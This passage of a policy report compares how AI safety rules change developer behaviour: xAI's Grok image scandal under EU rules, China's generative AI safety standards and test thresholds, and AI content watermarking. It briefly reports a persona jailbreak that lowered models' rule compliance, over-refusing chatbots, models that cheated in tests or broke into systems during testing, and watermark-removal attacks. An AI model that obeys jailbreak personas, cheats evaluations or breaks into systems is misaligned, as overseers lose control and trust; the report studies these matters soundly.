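The ban took effect almost eleven months after X restricted Grok, so it can't have caused the original restrictions. It could still stop xAI from loosening them later, which a voluntary policy would allow. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions help more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. She has a point about Grok, which was investigated several times under existing laws. But the Digital Services Act applies to platforms, while a ban on the tool itself can also cover the many nudification apps that have no connection to a platform.

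### How much does the scandal say about the safety chapter?

Grok's sexual images of real people are limited evidence of whether signing the safety chapter changed what xAI does. Such images are not among the four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to consider, and the main legal duties concerning them came from criminal law, data protection law and the Digital Services Act. If Grok Imagine runs on a separate model below the systemic-risk threshold, xAI may never have had to assess it under the Code.

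The safety chapter is somewhat relevant to the image tool, because signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. A company that interpreted these requirements broadly would probably have examined what its chatbot could do to a photo of a child. But xAI could have followed every commitment on weapons and cyberattacks without changing its image tool.

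The scandal does show how xAI treats a safeguard that is available, cheap to add and bad for engagement. In the adoption formula, B was negative because some users wanted what the safeguard would block. xAI left it out until the expected penalty rose sharply within two weeks. There is little reason to think xAI would be more willing to add an expensive safeguard against misuse without similar pressure.

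### What would count as uptake

The risk limits that xAI sets in advance under the Code matter only if it keeps to them, and its conduct shortly after signing was not encouraging. Its August 2025 safety framework required a model's rate of lying on the MASK test to be below 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week later the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

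xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that people would use it for programming, not as a general assistant. The argument has some merit, and the same critique considers MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic loss of control. But a company that makes an exception after seeing the result does not have a limit in any useful sense. If it believed that the test was wrong for programming models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

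It would be a real change if xAI postponed or restricted a release because a result exceeded a limit it had already set. Changes in testing would also count, such as restoring the manipulation and sabotage tests, extending safety tests to the image tool, and letting independent evaluators examine the version of each new model with the fewest safeguards. xAI took a step toward the last of these with Grok 4.20, when it gave outside testers an early version to probe for dangerous answers and deception. The safety sections of the Grok 4.5 card describe no such outside testing.

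The AI Office can best judge whether signing changed what xAI does, because it can compare the confidential reports with what xAI told the public. It could also check whether xAI protects Grok's weights from xAI's own staff, which the Code requires and the cards barely mention. Customers and the public cannot see these protections, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement in them to customer pressure or bad publicity.

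The closest thing to a restricted release so far is Grok 4.7, whose offensive hacking abilities xAI offers only to invited security partners. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, but in its announcement xAI did not connect the restriction to a test result or a limit, and described the arrangement as a service for defense research.

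## What do China's generative AI standards make developers do?

In China, many AI services have to go through a safety assessment before they open to the public, whereas a developer in the EU can launch a model first and answer the AI Office's questions later. The Chinese developer tests its training data and its model's answers, then submits a report. The tests have numerical pass marks, so it is much easier to tell whether a company has failed one than whether it has broken a promise to "protect children".

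### How a recommended standard became hard to avoid

The legal duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 lists what services must avoid, such as inciting subversion, discriminating and breaching privacy. Article 17 requires some services to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. But the Measures don't specify how many test questions a developer should ask its model, or how many bad answers are acceptable.

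National Technical Committee 260, part of China's standards administration, supplied these numbers in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document sets out an assessment that developers should carry out when they file. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation of that standard.

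The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. But a developer must file before opening a chatbot to the public, filing requires an assessment, and the standard describes the assessment officials expect.

The EU's Code of Practice is also a voluntary text that explains how to meet a binding law. The main difference is that a Chinese developer has to approach the regulator before launch. The chance of being caught (p in the adoption formula) is close to 1 for a well-known company that launches without filing, because anyone can see the product. Where other laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

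The regulator still has a lot of discretion. Under TC260-003, a developer that misses a requirement can explain why and show that another measure is equally effective. It can also describe how it plans to comply later. A report may conclude that the developer only partially meets the requirements, and TC260-003 doesn't specify whether officials should then refuse the filing.

Companies that are tested against the standard helped to draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and government institutes. The companies may have steered it towards their existing practices, in which case high compliance would be weak evidence that the standard changed what they do.

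### Which services have to file

The filing duty covers services that are open to the public in mainland China and have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. A general chatbot presumably qualifies, since it can discuss politics with millions of people, while a public tool that only removes noise from recordings might not. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers had filed 663 language models by 1 December 2025, but doesn't report how many applications officials rejected.

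Offering a model through a programming interface counts as providing a service. Foreign services have to follow the rules too, and the authorities can use "technical measures", such as blocking, against those that don't.

A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt. A bank could use its own unfiled model to summarize internal documents, and a developer could let an unreleased model write its software. The exemption also covers safety tests before release, and it was during such tests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems.

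The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights. A developer that only posts the weights for download is arguably not providing a service, though anyone who uses them to build a public chatbot is. TC260-003 partly closed this gap by requiring such services to use a foundation model that had already been filed. This gave developers a reason to file their open models if they wanted Chinese companies to build on them. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat this requirement.

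### What a developer has to test

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

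Some of this is political censorship, which protects the government rather than users. But developers use much the same techniques to stop a model criticizing the Communist Party as to stop it explaining how to build a bomb. They filter the training data, train the model on examples that people have labelled, and check what users type.

The developer first samples each source of training data, such as a website, and must reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters all the data that remains. The final assessment uses these samples and pass marks:

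| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
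| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under these limits, a collection of 10 billion web pages could contain 200 million unacceptable ones and still pass both checks of the training data.

Developers draw the test questions from banks they write themselves. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. Two more banks need at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Developers should update all three banks monthly and a separate library of at least 10,000 keywords weekly.

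Under TC260-003, a developer can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. This makes it harder for executives to blame a false report on a junior employee.

The regulator may ask for more than these minimums. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

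### A chatbot that fails by being too careful

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot for students. Its staff read 4,000 random training documents and reject 120, so 97% pass. Software accepts 98.6% of a larger sample. The staff then ask the model 1,000 questions and find 50 answers unacceptable, for a score of 95%. Software scores the model at 93%. The model refuses 294 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 98%.

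But it also refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 5%, or 15 questions. The chatbot fails the output test because the standard requires it to meet every threshold in the test.

The company finds that its model refuses almost any question that names an ethnic minority, including one about festival food. It relaxes the model's rules, and the number of wrong refusals falls to nine. But the model now refuses only 279 (93%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, so it fails again. To pass, the company has to train a model that can tell a question about a minority's customs from an attempt to stir up hatred against that minority.

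Without the last row of the table, a developer could pass the test by building a chatbot that refused every sensitive question.

### Can officials enforce the stricter requirements?

CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese AI industry. CSET gives no examples of companies evading them, but the concern is reasonable because a developer that spends an extra month cleaning its data may launch after its rivals.

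The tests of the model's behavior are probably manageable. For a text model, the minimum manual checks cover 5,600 documents and answers. At two minutes each, one person could finish them in about five weeks, and a team of ten in a few days. Writing the questions and retraining a model that fails would take longer, but a company the size of Alibaba can easily afford both.

The rules on personal information are far harder to meet. The assessor draws at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and every item that contains personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis, with no 4% allowance. If one item in a thousand lacked a valid basis, a sample of 4,000 would contain at least one violation about 98% of the time. Developers that collect billions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears in them, so they depend on how generously officials interpret the exceptions.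 We can't tell from the 663 filings how strict officials are about this, because the standard had been in force for only a month when Cui and colleagues' count ended.

Officials also have less control after a launch. The developer must repeat the assessment in-house after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define the word, so a company that updates its model every few weeks could call each update minor.

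At least one rule has become looser. TC260-003 required a service to take measures such as suspension against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the service choose how many such entries trigger these measures.

### Do Chinese models follow the content rules better?

Cui and colleagues, at Tongji University in Shanghai, tested 20 language models in Chinese, 11 of them foreign. They used 2,100 questions from an existing test of generative AI services and 203 new ones about China's constitution. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer followed the rules and whether it was a refusal.

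The researchers checked this method on 249 questions that three legal experts had also judged. The AI judges agreed with the majority of the experts 98.8% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only moderately well (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some answers were hard to classify even for experts.

On average, Chinese models complied more often than foreign models in all six categories of questions. The gap was widest on questions about the constitution and core socialist values and narrower on commercial matters. But five of the eleven foreign models also met the benchmark's threshold for compliance. The paper gives exact scores for ten of the models.

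| Chinese model | Compliance | Foreign model | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

The five Chinese models in the table average 89.2%, practically the same as the 88.6% average for the five foreign ones. Claude scores highest, although Anthropic doesn't offer it in mainland China and so has no filing to pass.

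Some models scored high by refusing many sensitive questions, since a refusal rarely breaks a content rule. The researchers note that this makes a model less useful. Other models, including Qwen, scored well while still giving substantive answers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law. Chinese developers presumably train on more Chinese text, much of it already censored, and sell mainly to Chinese customers. The models also differ in age and size. Yi 34B, the weakest of the ten, came out before 2024 and so predates TC260-003. Its low score fits the idea that the rules improved later models, but developers everywhere were getting better at training models to refuse.

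Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute published the 2,100 older questions in 2024, so any developer could have trained on them. Chinese developers had more reason to, because both institutions also helped draft the national standard. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

The differences between categories are more informative than the overall gap. The Chinese rules cover both commercial violations and politics. Foreign companies have their own reasons to keep a model from helping with fraud or leaking trade secrets, but little commercial reason to make it defend the Chinese constitution. The gap is widest where developers have the least commercial reason to comply, as one would expect if the law had an effect, but Chinese training data would produce a similar pattern.

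Cui and colleagues also tried to break the models' safeguards by telling each model to adopt an "anti-socialist" persona that rejected the Interim Measures. In a second version, they also forbade the model to refuse. Chinese models' compliance rose from 97.0% to 98.8% with the persona alone, but fell to 90.6% with both instructions. Foreign models' compliance fell from 88.6% to 75.4% with the persona alone and to 61.4% with both.

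The Chinese models' political safeguards work in practice, at least under some pressure. This is partly because the models refused more often, with the refusal rate rising from 80% to 98% when the researchers added the persona. The experiment can't show whether the same models would resist someone who wanted help with a virus, because the persona was explicitly political.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

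The 2025 standard contains no test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or whether it can escape human control. A question about weapons could fall under terrorism, national security or endangering people's health, but a developer could fill its quota for each of these risks without asking about weapons.

The standard also tests which questions a model will answer rather than what it can do. A model with advanced knowledge of virology could pass by refusing 300 crude questions, even if an attacker could extract that knowledge in small steps. The standard does require developers to monitor for malicious inputs and check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, but it doesn't mention theft of the weights.

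The earlier document, TC260-003, went slightly further. Developers had to pay close attention to AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test or pass mark for this requirement, and the 2025 standard omits it.

The Chinese government addresses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, but the framework is non-binding guidance. The standards may emphasize content because of who runs the filing system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China, which receives the filings, as a content control agency. The agency had only a marginal role in AI policy before officials saw what generative AI could do.

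Chinese developers' work on these risks is therefore mostly voluntary. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. In July 2025, five more signed an updated pledge, which also calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

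Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI also promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. None of these three Chinese companies had done so by December 2025. Five of the other 17 signatories had also failed to publish one.

Companies do more safety testing than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the results. In July 2025 two Chinese institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, published a model safety framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. It recommends specific public tests of biological knowledge. Any developer can use the framework and the tests for free, but doing so may delay a release.

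*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes requiring a safety framework and tests for catastrophic risks before a filing is approved. This seems like a good way to reach reluctant developers, because the filing system already exists and companies can't easily avoid it. The requirement would miss models that a company only uses internally, and possibly those it only releases for download.

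### Do developers improve what the regulator measures?

A developer facing a numerical test has an incentive to raise its score with as little effort as possible, which may not make the model safer. The Chinese standard allows several ways to do this.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together, not to each risk. A main question bank of 2,000 needs only 100 questions on commercial violations, so a chatbot that answered all of them unacceptably would lose about five percentage points and could still pass. The eight political risks need at least 400 questions, so a chatbot that failed all of those would lose about 20 points and its application would fail.

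The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require them to keep the training questions separate from the test questions, so a model could do well because it was trained on the questions in the test. The monthly updates help, provided that the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

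Woo reported in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialized agencies now help AI companies pass the test. These agencies could spread good safety techniques to small companies that lack the staff to develop their own. They could also teach companies how to pass with as little change as possible. The agencies' existence shows that companies take the test seriously, but it doesn't show which kind of help they are buying.

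The evidence fits the claim that developers improve what the regulator measures, at least for political content. Chinese models outperform foreign ones most on the subjects that the standard weights most heavily, and their lead grew from about 8 to 29 percentage points when researchers tried to break the models' safeguards. Few Chinese developers publish any results on the dangers that the standard barely covers.

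However, the missing requirement can't be the only reason for this silence. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests for weapons and cyberattacks before any law required them to. China's standard doesn't cover cheating by AI agents either, yet the two models that cheated the most in Gray Swan's tests were American.

There is also no good evidence that the content test has made Chinese developers neglect other risks. They might have spent just as little on testing for weapons risks without it. The filing system has probably led them to acquire staff and software that would make such tests cheaper to add.

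### The standards that came next

In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building their own safety benchmark for AI models. The initiative addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. If the authorities keep the benchmark questions secret, developers will find it much harder to train models specifically to pass.

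A broader industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) reports that the standard covers the whole life of an AI system and also applies to companies that use AI made by others. They have to identify risks and grade each one as severe, high, medium or low. The standard also calls for independent audits of models, which the content standard does not.

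The published examples of these grades concern damage to organizations. A small financial loss is a low risk, while a leak of critical data or the shutdown of an essential business function is severe. This could make companies examine AI agents that can delete files or move money more closely. But a company could still grade its risks carefully without checking whether its model helps people make weapons. This standard is also a recommended one, and the report on it doesn't tie it to filing, so companies may have less reason to follow it than to pass the content test.

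Two days later, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and create safety standards for every stage from data and computing power to use. According to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Chinese news report, developers and operators will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under lighter rules.

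If a disclosure duty applies before a model is released to the public, it could cover the accidents during testing that the filing system misses. The announcement set no pass marks and didn't specify whether developers will have to test models for loss of control or for help with weapons. Until the authorities publish the rules, Chinese developers have a strong legal reason to measure what their chatbots say about politics and a much weaker one to measure whether their models could help with an attack.

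## What happened to content marking when it went from published to compulsory?

Content marking identifies AI-generated material through visible labels, metadata or watermarks. It is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a mandate, because the main techniques were public years before EU law required them. In summer 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would develop ways for users to recognize AI content (Tech Brew, 2023). Google DeepMind unveiled its SynthID watermark later that year. The EU's marking requirement took effect on 2 August 2026.

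Marking is also easier to check than most safety techniques. Outsiders can't see how a company guards its model weights, but they can download a picture and look for a mark.

### How a file carries its mark

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator that follows it takes these steps:

1. It writes a record of the picture's origin, including the fact that an AI tool made it.
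2. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature against a list of trusted companies. If someone has changed the picture or faked the record, the check fails.

The signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, which often happens by accident. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A screenshot also loses the record because it creates a new file.

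An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to a picture's pixels. The pattern depends on a secret key, and a detector with the key measures how well a picture matches the pattern. SynthID adds its pattern while the model creates the picture. According to Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity*, this gives a mark a better chance of surviving compression and cropping.

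A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a watermark can survive a crop. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 small patches of a picture slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. An unmarked picture would match the pattern in about 5,000 patches by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. A picture that matches in 5,500 is ten standard deviations above chance, so it is almost certainly marked. If three quarters of the picture is cropped away, 2,500 patches remain. About 1,375 of them match, compared with 1,250 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 25. That is still five standard deviations above chance, but keeping a much smaller piece of the picture or compressing it heavily would eventually make the watermark undetectable.

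A C2PA record can hold more detail than a watermark, and anyone can read it without the company's help. A watermark is harder to lose but useless to people without a detector. The two methods therefore work best together. In a blog post, OpenAI described using both C2PA and SynthID, which it has extended to audio.

### Fifty image generators before the rules

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University checked how many image generators marked their output before EU law required it. Their study later appeared in a journal as *Missing the Mark* (2026).

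The researchers chose 50 widely used generators, mostly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, plus popular ones on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, using a harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a generator refused, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then examined the metadata, ran the C2PA checker and two watermark detectors, and read the companies' documentation and any public code.

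| Kind of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App under its own brand, underlying model undisclosed | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% figure is generous. Five of the 19 generators marked only some of their images, leaving 14 (28%) that marked them consistently. Another six, including Midjourney and xAI, relied entirely on plain metadata, which is easy to remove, with no C2PA signature. Five of the nine generators with visible labels let users turn them off or pay to remove them, which probably explains why the 2025 version of the study gives 8% for visible labels in its abstract and the 2026 version gives 18%.

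Small apps lagged furthest behind, and the price of watermarking doesn't explain why. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models power many of these apps, use a watermarking library that anyone can download for free, so app developers could have used the same technique at almost no cost. Rijsbosch and colleagues still found no such watermark in many of the apps built on those models.

In the adoption formula, the likely reason is a low or negative B. Customers often want pictures that don't look artificial, and a small app gains little from helping others detect AI pictures. Large companies have more to gain, because many also run a social network or search engine that they don't want to fill with unmarked AI pictures, and because training new models on AI-generated images can make those models worse. But even these companies rarely used visible labels, which customers notice.

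The study may have missed some watermarks, because a company can use one without disclosing it or releasing a detector. It is also an imperfect baseline for voluntary marking, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and the developers of some of the 19 generators may have added marks in anticipation of the requirement.

### China's labelling rules

China made detailed marking compulsory eleven months before the EU did. Its Labelling Measures and a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, both took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard is mandatory, unlike the one for chatbot safety tests, which is only recommended.

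OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review of the first ten months, says that companies that generate content must put hidden metadata in every file, with the provider's name or code and a content number. They must also add a visible label if the content could confuse the public. The standard specifies how wide a visible mark on an image should be.

The rules also apply after the file leaves the generator. App stores have to check whether an app generates AI content and, if so, whether it labels it. Platforms have to check uploads for AI content and label it, even when they only suspect that AI made it. Users have to declare AI content when they post it.

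MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reports first-year figures from Beijing's internet regulator. In Beijing, 68 major companies had adopted both visible and hidden labels. Companies had labelled 597 billion items when generating them, and more than 800 million during distribution.

These numbers show that marking happens on a huge scale, but they don't measure how often it fails. The regulator didn't report how many items lacked a label, and we can't get a detection rate by dividing 800 million by 597 billion, because people never post most of what they generate.

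China also lacks a clear baseline for comparison, because some labelling was already compulsory before the September 2025 rules. Less detailed rules had required both hidden and visible labels since January 2023, and a narrower duty for audio and video dates from 2020. Nobody seems to have measured how many Chinese services followed these earlier rules before September 2025.

ByteDance's different treatment of its markets is a better clue. Its Chinese image and video service Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' content. Its overseas video service Seedance 2.0, which doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules, omits watermarks by default. ByteDance can add them, so the rules are the most natural explanation for the difference. However, OCPL's comparison seems to concern visible watermarks and doesn't establish whether Seedance files contain hidden metadata.

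Even in China, paying customers of Dreamina can avoid the visible watermark, as paying customers of some apps in the Maastricht study could. The Measures allow this if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the company keeps a log for at least six months, but the hidden metadata has to stay. ByteDance can therefore legally charge customers to remove a label they dislike.

Chinese regulators have punished companies for missing labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* records a group of completed investigations in February 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that in April regulators took measures ranging from inquiries to warnings against three more platforms and penalized the individuals responsible.

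### Article 50 and its code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The mark must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Deployers, which use AI systems to publish content, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

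The duties began on 2 August 2026 for deployers and for systems launched since then. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The ban on nudification tools began the same day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to mark its output risks the same maximum fine as a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models.

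The rules exempt tools that only assist with editing and some uses in criminal investigations. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking when the December deadline arrived. Providers therefore had to comply before they knew exactly what regulators would accept.

A separate voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, fills some of this gap. It works much like the Code for general-purpose models, but the European Commission says national authorities will assess the methods of companies that don't sign, so these companies may each have to persuade several regulators.

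About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council both signed the providers' section, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI content the signatories produce.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta signed the providers' section. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the Code for general-purpose models a year earlier. The signatories don't include xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Stability AI, or the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. Article 50 still binds these companies if they offer their systems in the EU, and some already mark their output. Adobe, for example, is a leading supporter of C2PA, and its Firefly generator used both kinds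 of mark in the Maastricht study.

Black Forest Labs matters more as a signatory than its size suggests, because it supplies models to many small apps. The Act's marking duty applies to finished AI systems such as apps, not to developers that only supply the underlying model, but Black Forest Labs signed anyway. If it builds a robust watermark into its models, the apps' output would be marked unless their developers deliberately removed the watermark, even if they forgot to add one themselves.

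### What providers changed

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic and several other major providers made the change to comply with the AI Act. The method slightly influences which words the model chooses, adds no hidden characters and can't identify the user.

Some critics objected that watermarking inevitably makes writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the transparency code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The dispute suggests why developers were slow to watermark text voluntarily, since even a harmless watermark can put customers off.

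Anthropic also started adding C2PA metadata to images and other files, according to 新浪网's *2026年AI音乐已以假乱真到需强制留痕* (2026). The same article reports that Suno announced hidden watermarks for its AI-generated music that month, although it hadn't signed the code.

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with at least a million users in the state to offer a public tool for detecting their content. It took effect on the same day as Article 50, so it is nearly impossible to tell which law prompted a company that sells in both places to act. Anthropic's text watermark is an exception because the company named the EU law as its reason.

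### Can anyone find the mark afterwards?

A mark helps the public only if someone can read it and tell them the result. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

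Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months, before either the EU or the California rules applied. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content. So marks can survive an upload when both the generator and the platform support them.

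Some failures began when the content was generated. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to content from its meta.ai site. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that writes the standard, so it almost certainly knew about the technique. It has since signed the EU's transparency code, but no published test shows whether its content now carries the metadata.

Article 50 won't necessarily fix the platforms' part of the problem, because it puts duties on the companies that supply or use AI systems but none on a platform that only hosts other people's posts. A picture could be marked as the article requires, keep that mark, and still appear on Instagram without a label.

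China does put this duty on platforms, and they still miss a lot. OCPL cites a researcher who found many unlabelled AI videos on the social network Rednote in February 2026. OCPL's own check in June found more on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither check produced a failure rate, so we can't compare Chinese platforms with the ones Indicator tested.

Platforms can look for traces of AI when the metadata is missing, but this is unreliable. OCPL reports that commercial detectors were 91% accurate on fully AI-generated images but 55% accurate when AI had altered only part of a real picture. Detectors also mistake human work for AI, and some Chinese artists now livestream their work to prove that they drew it themselves.

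Deliberate removal is a bigger problem than accidental loss. In June 2026, 尹 reported in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* that Chinese platforms labelled unaltered AI images within ten minutes but missed copies that had been through cheap removal tools. Invisible watermarks can fail too. The United Nations University describes an attack that cut the detection rate for SynthID from 100% to about 21%. A marking duty will therefore do more to identify AI content that people share carelessly than content from a determined forger.

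The newest audit, which Indicator ran with the human rights organization WITNESS in August 2026, tested the detectors that companies provide. It included 243 tests and covered 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every image from the company's own generator.

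These results came within weeks of the new rules, and companies with older systems still had until December to comply with the EU's. But if a company can't recognize its own pictures, its compliance is mostly formal. The EU's transparency code could help, because according to the IPTC it will let others build automated tools that recognize AI content even after the metadata is gone. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's detector by hand.

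### How much did the law cause?

No published audit since August 2026 seems to have measured what share of AI output carries a mark in the EU or China. The period after 2 December is only days old, and no study comparable to the Maastricht one covers it. Any estimate of the EU law's effect therefore has to rely on what companies did earlier and what they have announced.

The law probably did little to increase the number of large developers that mark their images in some way. In the Maastricht study, eight of the ten generators from companies with their own models already marked their images, so a mandate could add at most two. It could still improve the marks, because three of those eight (Ideogram, Midjourney and xAI) used only plain metadata, which is unlikely to qualify as "robust".

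The effect on text is probably much larger. Anthropic cited the AI Act as its reason, and a text watermark brings a developer few commercial benefits and some complaints. Indicator notes that some of the companies it tested committed to watermarking only after the EU and California rules began. Publication alone does not seem to have led to uptake in these cases.

A mandate could add the most among small apps, since 29 of the 40 generators outside the first group had no machine-readable mark. Small apps are also the hardest to reach. Only three of the 40 companies whose location the researchers recorded were in an EU country. National authorities, which must enforce Article 50, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026 just eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, started work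 on 28 October.

Regulators can check for content marking without asking companies for documents, an advantage they lack with most safety techniques. The Maastricht researchers published their detection tool, so an authority could download a few pictures from each of a thousand apps and find most of the apps that don't use a standard mark. That would raise p in the adoption formula with little effort. A small developer abroad may still ignore the fine, but would find it harder to ignore Apple or Google if they made marking a condition for staying in their app stores, as China already requires of app stores there.

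## What happened to safety frameworks when US states made them compulsory?

Safety frameworks went from one company's idea to a legal duty in less than two and a half years. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though no law required them to. Meta and xAI did not adopt frameworks just because other companies had published theirs.

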